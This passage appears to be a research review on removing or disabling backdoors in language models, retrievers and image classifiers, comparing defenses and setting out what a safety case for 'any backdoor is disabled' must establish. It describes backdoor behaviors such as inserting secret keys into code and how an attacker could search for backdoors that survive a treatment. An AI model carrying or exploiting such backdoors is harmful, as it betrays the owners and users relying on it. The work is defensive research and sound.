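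The eight triggers also looked alike, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three strange words, as the researchers point out. An attacker could use a different form of trigger, or design a backdoor that can only be removed by changes the owner is unlikely to make.

### When only the planted backdoor disappears

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, September 2026) found no such transfer. It studied retrievers, the models that choose which documents a search agent reads. The backdoor makes a retriever return unhelpful documents when a question contains the word "author", so the agent gives worse answers.

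Researchers tried to remove a backdoor from a retriever with BPO, a method developed for image classifiers. In one version, they planted a second trigger that made the retriever return one particular document, then trained it to return the correct documents again. On 512 training examples, the chosen document ranked first 100% of the time after they planted the second trigger and 0% after they retrained the retriever.

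The original backdoor still worked. The table gives the agent's F1 score on two sets of questions. F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones.

| Questions | Original trigger | Before BPO | After BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Absent | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| HotpotQA | Present | 28.1 | 26.0 |
| TriviaQA | Absent | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| TriviaQA | Present | 48.7 | 48.0 |

An owner can check only whether the planted backdoor is gone, and this experiment shows that the check can pass while the original backdoor is intact.

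The results may differ because some backdoors use an ability the model already has, while others add something specific. Bouger and colleagues cite evidence that the French and German triggers in Gaperon activate mostly the same attention heads that normally determine the output language. Backdoors that use the same parts of the model may be easy to disable together. A backdoor that writes "MY NAME IS BOB" has to store a particular phrase. The backdoor in this retriever seems to be similar, because its scores match those of a backdoor that Xu, Hua and Xiao trained to return one fixed document. If so, there is no obvious reason why unlearning an association with some other document would affect it.

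The form of the trigger could also matter. "Author" is a common word, and a model can learn to ignore an odd planted trigger without changing how it responds to common words. Or the method may be the cause, since BPO was designed for images and Xu, Hua and Xiao leave a version for retrievers to future work. The order of planting is a less likely explanation, because removal in Gaperon spread between backdoors planted at different stages. Varying the trigger's form and the backdoor's behavior separately could help decide between these explanations.

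### Using several known backdoors

A defender can also study a collection of known backdoors to learn what they have in common. ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form* (2026), uses pairs of clean and backdoored models to build a prototype of how backdoors typically change weights. It then finds the layers of the suspect model that match this prototype and weakens only the matching parts. A clean model should match poorly, so it should lose little performance. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also starts from known backdoors. It combines their internal representations, then fine-tunes the model to recover.

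*Plato's Form* reports a better balance between removing backdoors and preserving performance than six other defenses on two language models, including against adaptive backdoors. Adaptive backdoors are a harder test than BEEAR or CROW has faced. Protection against an unknown backdoor still depends on whether it resembles the backdoors used to build the prototype.

### Merging and weight noise

If an owner has a clean model with the same architecture, averaging the two sets of weights might dilute a backdoor:

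W = (1 − t)W_suspect + tW_clean

As t increases, less of the backdoor remains, but also less of what the suspect model learned for its task. Fine-mixing, which *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes, merges the suspect model with the pretrained model it came from, then fine-tunes the result on a small clean dataset. Fine-mixing assumes that the pretrained model is clean, so it does not protect against poisoned pretraining data. *Lethe* (2025) instead trains a clean model on less than 10% as many examples as the original training used, and merges it with the suspect model.

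The owner can't measure attack success, so they can't easily tell how large t has to be. Min, Qin and colleagues mixed the weights of defended and backdoored image classifiers, and found that the share of backdoored weights needed to revive the backdoor depended heavily on the defense.

Choosing an amount is also a problem for the noise that Liu and colleagues proposed adding to the weights before fine-tuning. In a related test from the CROW experiments, the researchers rounded each weight to four bits, which is not random noise but also changes nearly every weight slightly. Rounding reduced average attack success for the refusal backdoors from 84.1% to 39.5% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 85.3% to 83.3% in Mistral 7B.

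### Whether a student inherits the backdoor

In distillation, the suspect model can be either the student or the teacher that the student imitates.

W2SDefense, a 2024 method that Min, Pham and colleagues describe, trains the suspect model to imitate a clean teacher. Any backdoor is therefore in the student's weights from the start. If the trigger never appears in the training prompts, imitation may leave the backdoor in place, as fine-tuning on clean data can.

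Distilling the suspect model into a fresh student, as an owner could do against a signature backdoor, avoids this problem. But the student can still inherit a backdoor if its trigger occurs naturally in the prompts. If a share q of n prompts contains the trigger, the student's training data will contain about nq examples of the backdoor behavior. If the trigger is a rare string, nq is close to zero. If it is a year mentioned in one of every 1,000 prompts, 250,000 prompts would produce about 250 examples, which is the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining. Distillation may require a different number because it is a different kind of training, but the owner would in effect be poisoning the student's data.

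Filtering the teacher's replies before training could reduce this risk if the owner can recognize the planted behavior. It is fairly easy to recognize when a reply complies with a harmful request, but harder to spot a subtle flaw in code.

### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

If a detector has already found the trigger, the model's owner can target the backdoor directly. Kim and colleagues' October 2026 method, NEEDLE, does this without training. It compares the model's average activations on prompts with and without the trigger to find a backdoor direction in each layer. It then edits the weights so that each layer's components no longer write in that direction.

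Removing b alone can also weaken the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, because the two overlap. In one Gemma model, it increased the rate of harmful replies by 14.0 points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four directions related to refusal, the columns of a matrix R, and protects them. Each weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb

The vector u is the part of b that doesn't overlap with the refusal directions. The formula removes the output along b (bᵀW′ = 0) and leaves the output along the refusal directions unchanged (RᵀW′ = RᵀW). A further correction accounts for the effects of editing earlier layers. With these protections, harmful replies increased by 5.8 points.

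Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with other defenses on six backdoors, three of which use a trigger from *Sleeper Agents*. BD-VAX, one of the other defenses, creates its own backdoored versions of the model to find suspicious components, then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model. The table gives average attack success.

| Defense | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
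| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Fine-tuning with the trigger almost eliminated four of the six backdoors in each model, but the two that insert a secret key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. This is surprising, because a similar treatment thoroughly removed backdoors from image classifiers. The training prompts were general instructions, so the models probably learned to ignore the trigger in those but not in requests for code. Knowing the trigger may therefore not be enough if the owner doesn't know when the backdoor acts.

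NEEDLE completely stopped the code backdoors, but its direction came from coding prompts, so it also relied on knowing the kind of task. It was less effective against backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests, because it protects the directions involved in refusal. In Qwen, these refusal backdoors still worked 11.5% and 15.5% of the time.

The main experiments do not test NEEDLE against retraining on poisoned examples or against an adaptive attacker, who might spread a backdoor over several directions. By default, NEEDLE edits only layers 12 to 34, so earlier layers may still recognize the trigger, and later training might reconnect those layers to the planted behavior. When Kim and colleagues edited all 34 layers of one Gemma model, attack success fell from 3% to zero, but the loss of benchmark performance rose from 0.2% to 4.1%.

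## What a claim that any backdoor is disabled must establish

An owner who has treated a suspect model cannot test it with an unknown trigger, so the argument that the treatment worked must rest on other evidence. Engineers in nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control present such arguments as safety cases. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as evidence plus an argument from that evidence to a claim that a system is safe in a particular setting. The writer keeps splitting the claim into sub-claims until a test, proof or record can support each one directly.

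A good safety case also lists its defeaters, the doubts that would undermine it if correct. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each doubt, which assumptions that judgment relies on, and how badly the doubt could damage the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which includes a safety case for advanced AI, treats an open doubt as a place where the argument needs more support, not as a reason to reject the case.

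Current guidance covers part of the argument that any backdoor in a model is disabled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defenses, presents pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to repair a model after someone has detected a backdoor in it. An owner who uses them without detecting a backdoor has to supply the rest of the argument.

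### A claim that evidence can support or refute

"Any backdoor in this model no longer works" leaves open which backdoors it covers and how often a trigger may still succeed. A checkable version is

for every backdoor b in class B: Pr[T(f_b) shows the harmful behavior on t_b(x)] ≤ p

Here f_b is a model with backdoor b, T is the treatment, and t_b(x) is an ordinary input x with b's trigger added. The probability is over ordinary inputs and any randomness in the treatment or the model's replies.

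How small p must be depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. At the 5% threshold that Xu and colleagues use for a cleared backdoor, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once. If the owner wants at most a 5% chance that any of 10,000 such attempts works, p can be at most about one in 195,000. Vassilev and colleagues leave each organization to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

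For some models, no treatment could make p that low. An image classifier with ten classes and no backdoor already assigns about a tenth of triggered images to the attacker's class, so its owner would have to limit the increase over that rate instead.

A limit that holds only on average over inputs also gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the input. If a trigger still works for 1% of loan applicants, and always for the same ones, the attacker can sell it only to them. Against this attacker, the limit has to hold for each input separately.

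Even a precise claim about B and T is only part of what the owner needs. To conclude that the treated model is safe from backdoors, the owner has to defend five premises:

1. B includes every backdoor the attacker could have planted.
2. The attacker could not prepare the backdoor for T.
3. T works on every backdoor in B.
4. T creates no new harm.
5. Nothing done later restores the backdoor.

### Defining the class by what the attacker could do

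Many defenses implicitly define B by what a trigger looks like. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers designed most of them for convolutional image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. If B includes only fixed patterns, it leaves out triggers such as writing styles and topics, which an attacker can choose instead.

A definition based on the attacker's access is harder to evade. For instance, B could be every backdoor that someone could plant by adding up to 250 documents to the training text. The evidence would be records of who trained the model, where the data came from and who could change the weights. If the records show that outsiders could only add data, B can leave out Cao and colleagues' path of inactive neurons, which an attacker has to write into the weights. If a record were false or incomplete, this premise would fail, and the owner could widen B or retrain the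 model under better control.

An attacker may have access to more than the weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe architectural backdoors, which an attacker builds into the structure of the network. Retraining the weights might leave such a backdoor in place. The owner could instead rebuild the network from a trusted design and load only the weights into it.

Reused models need the same scrutiny. In an example by Paterson and colleagues, the developers of a car's road-sign detector start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, because the driving scenes are similar and reusing the network saves training. The similarity suggests that the detector will be accurate, but it doesn't show who could have tampered with the truck's network.

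B also cannot include every conceivable backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if most training photographs of one person show her in a red hat, a face recognizer may learn to associate the hat with her name, whether or not an attacker chose the photographs. A treatment that erased every such association would also erase much of what the network needs.

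### Whether the attacker could prepare

Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor's success rate after later training was 76% if the attacker had prepared for that training, compared with 20% otherwise. The attacker prepared without seeing the developer's data. Tests on backdoors made without such preparation therefore support the claim that any backdoor is disabled only if the attacker had no chance to prepare.

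Dates can be evidence that a supplier did not test a backdoor against the treatment. Suppose the supplier delivered a model in 2024, and the owner recorded a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If researchers invented the treatment in 2026, the supplier could not have tested against it. But a backdoor built to survive ordinary fine-tuning might also survive a newer treatment that works in a similar way.

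Keeping the method secret from the attacker is weaker evidence that any backdoor is disabled. Egashira and colleagues' attack on pruned language models usually worked even though the attacker did not know which pruning method the user would choose.

An owner can also drop this premise and test the treatment against people who know it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defense also try to break it. Paterson and colleagues want the final tests to be deliberately difficult and independent of the model's developers. For a backdoor treatment, a separate team could run the training as an attacker would and try to produce a backdoor that survives the treatment.

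If the team succeeds, the claim is false for any class of backdoors that includes the team's. If the team fails, the claim gains support against attackers with similar skill, time and computing power, so the safety case should state how much of each the team had. Failure after a small effort is weak evidence, since Khilar's detector did well on ordinary backdoors but failed once the attacker trained against it.

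### Sixty successes in sixty tests

Suppose a laboratory plants 60 backdoors independently, each in its own model, and the treatment disables all of them. Let q be the share of such backdoors on which the treatment fails. The chance of seeing no failure in 60 tests is (1 − q)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

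Sixty successes in a row are therefore compatible with a treatment that fails on almost one backdoor in 20. With one failure among the 60, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 7.7%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure.

Unlike the failure rate q, p limits how often the trigger of a single backdoor still works after treatment. The laboratory has to measure how often the trigger works separately in each of the 60 models. If none of 299 triggered inputs produces the harmful behavior, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the trigger for that backdoor works less than 1% of the time. Running a few hundred inputs takes little compute compared with training another backdoored model.

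The bound of 4.9% applies only to backdoors drawn in the same way as the 60 in the test. If the laboratory planted ten backdoors with each of six attack methods, it has tested only six methods. Even if those six were a random sample of all methods, the upper bound on the share of methods that defeat the treatment would be 39%.

Even one method can give very different results in different setups. Xu and colleagues applied fine-tuning to networks with a BadNets patch backdoor, and it cleared all 11 networks in one experimental setup but only 1 of 8 in another. The 11 successes give an upper bound of 24% on the failure rate, but the observed rate in the second setup was 87.5%. The bound was valid for networks trained as in the first setup, and those in the second were trained differently.

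An attacker's choice of backdoor is even less like a random draw. Suppose the treatment fails on 1% of the backdoors that the laboratory's procedure would produce. It then has a 55% chance of passing all 60 tests. An attacker who knows the treatment can follow the same procedure, apply the treatment to each backdoored model and discard those whose backdoor stops working. Within 299 attempts, the attacker has a 95% chance of finding a backdoor that survives, and can then deliver the untreated version of that model.

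In symbols, let fail(b) be 1 if the treatment fails on backdoor b and 0 if it works, and let D be the distribution from which the laboratory drew its backdoors. The tests put a limit on

q = the average of fail(b) over b drawn from D

but the claim requires

the maximum of fail(b) over all b in B = 0

Against an attacker who can search like this, a small q mostly makes the search longer. An attacker who understands why the treatment works may not need to search. Cao and colleagues, for example, designed their path so that clean images would almost never activate it.

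The owner could choose a treatment at random from many after the model arrives, so the attacker would need a backdoor that survives most of them. This helps only if such backdoors are rare, and the owner would have to test that too.

### Harm caused by the treatment

Paterson and colleagues require their example detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames with one within 80 meters, and to report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames. A treatment that made the detector miss every sign would disable many backdoors but make the car more dangerous. Xu and colleagues found that one defense, ABL, ruined 41 of 50 networks trained with almost no poisoned images.

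Average accuracy can hide more selective damage. If the owner's clean examples include no foggy scenes, fine-pruning might delete neurons the detector needs in fog, and a test that also lacked fog would show no loss. Paterson and colleagues recommend a final test set with extra difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light, which could reveal the damage. The owner of a language model would also need to check refusals, since CROW made one Gemma model more likely to give harmful replies.

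A treatment can activate a dormant backdoor, as pruning did in one of Yang and colleagues' image classifiers, and accuracy tests would not show it. A laboratory can include dormant backdoors among its test cases and count each one that the treatment activates as a failure. As with other backdoors, the results support the claim only for dormant backdoors like those tested.

An owner could limit the harm by treating only models that set off a detector. Neural Cleanse, for example, leaves a network unchanged if its detector finds nothing. When Xu and colleagues forced it to repair networks that had no backdoor, accuracy fell by 3.4 points. But with this approach, a backdoor that the detector missed would go untreated, which is the problem neutralization was supposed to avoid.

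### Changes made after the treatment

Tests run right after the treatment do not establish that a backdoor will stay disabled if the owner later modifies the model. In experiments by Min, Qin and colleagues, further training with a single poisoned image restored a backdoor that had seemed to be gone.

To test whether later changes to a model could restore a disabled backdoor, a laboratory can plant a backdoor, apply the treatment, fine-tune and compress the model as the owner intends to, and then measure how often the attack succeeds. If outsiders could influence the later training data, the laboratory should include a few poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. Any later step that the laboratory did not try could still undo the treatment.

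The owner can also guard against later changes to the model, for instance by recording a hash of the treated weights and refusing to run any version that doesn't match it. *Defeater Cards* recommends writing down the assumptions behind each judgment so that a change in circumstances prompts a new review. One assumption might be that nobody has trained or compressed the model since the last test. If someone then compressed it, the owner would need to test the new version before relying on the claim again.

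Vassilev and colleagues advise organizations to monitor quantized models continuously. Monitoring can catch misbehavior on ordinary inputs early, but it can reveal a backdoor with a secret trigger only after someone uses the trigger.

### Assumptions an attacker can break

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their mitigators disable any backdoor in a sufficiently accurate suspect model, so the owner doesn't need to test a sample of backdoors or argue that the attacker could not prepare for the mitigation.

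Tests on planted backdoors rely on the real backdoor resembling the planted ones, and a supplier can break that assumption by choosing a different backdoor. The proof relies on an assumption about the correct labels, and the supplier cannot affect whether that assumption holds.

An assumption about labels can still be wrong from the start, but more labelled data can help an owner find the mistake. The owner cannot learn what a particular attacker chose by running more experiments with planted backdoors.

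The theorem's assumptions must also hold in the owner's situation. Paterson and colleagues describe a proof that a classifier's answers on a set of test images stay correct up to some level of simulated fog. To use it, the developers must argue that the simulation resembles real fog and that fog on the road stays below that level. An owner who relies on a mitigator would likewise have to argue that real inputs follow the distribution assumed in its proof.

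Descriptions of a theorem can also overstate it. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves only that efficient tests cannot detect its backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues call them "information-theoretically" undetectable, which would mean that even unlimited computing power could not reveal them.

### Two treatments with the same weakness

If no single treatment is reliable enough, an owner may apply two. For backdoors drawn from the same distribution,

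Pr[both fail] = Pr[T₁ fails] × Pr[T₂ fails, given that T₁ fails]

Suppose treatments T₁ and T₂ each fail on 5% of backdoors. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.25% of backdoors, but if T₂ fails on every backdoor that survives T₁, both fail on 5%, the same as T₁ alone.

Many of the treatments share a weakness. For example, fine-tuning and I-BAU both fail against Cao and colleagues' path because they rely on clean or slightly altered images. Fine-pruning combines two treatments with different weaknesses, but it still failed against the logic gate in *DF-LoGiT*.

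To find out how much T₂ adds, a laboratory has to try it on backdoors that survive T₁, and ordinary tests produce few of these. If T₁ leaves 3 of 60 backdoors working and T₂ disables all three, the upper bound on T₂'s failure rate among the survivors is still 63%. Showing directly that the combination fails on at most 0.25% of backdoors would take about 1,200 tests without a failure. It takes less work to build backdoors designed to survive T₁ and try T₂ on those.

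Treatments can also interfere with each other. Paterson and colleagues say developers who combine training techniques in a new way should show that the combination does not undermine the expected benefit. For example, when Yang and colleagues applied I-BAU and then pruned the network, the backdoor that pruning activates still worked 76% of the time.

The evidence for two treatments can also share a weakness. The safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists two claims' reliance on the same evaluation method as a defeater. An owner who tested both treatments on the same 60 backdoors would have a similar problem, since neither test would cover a kind of backdoor missing from the set.

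A safeguard outside the model is less likely to fail for the same reason as a treatment of the weights. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage from attacker-controlled outputs. For example, if Zhan and colleagues' programming agent had no permission to read the password file, the attack would fail even with the backdoor intact. Permissions offer less protection for a loan classifier, because the harmful output is an ordinary approval.
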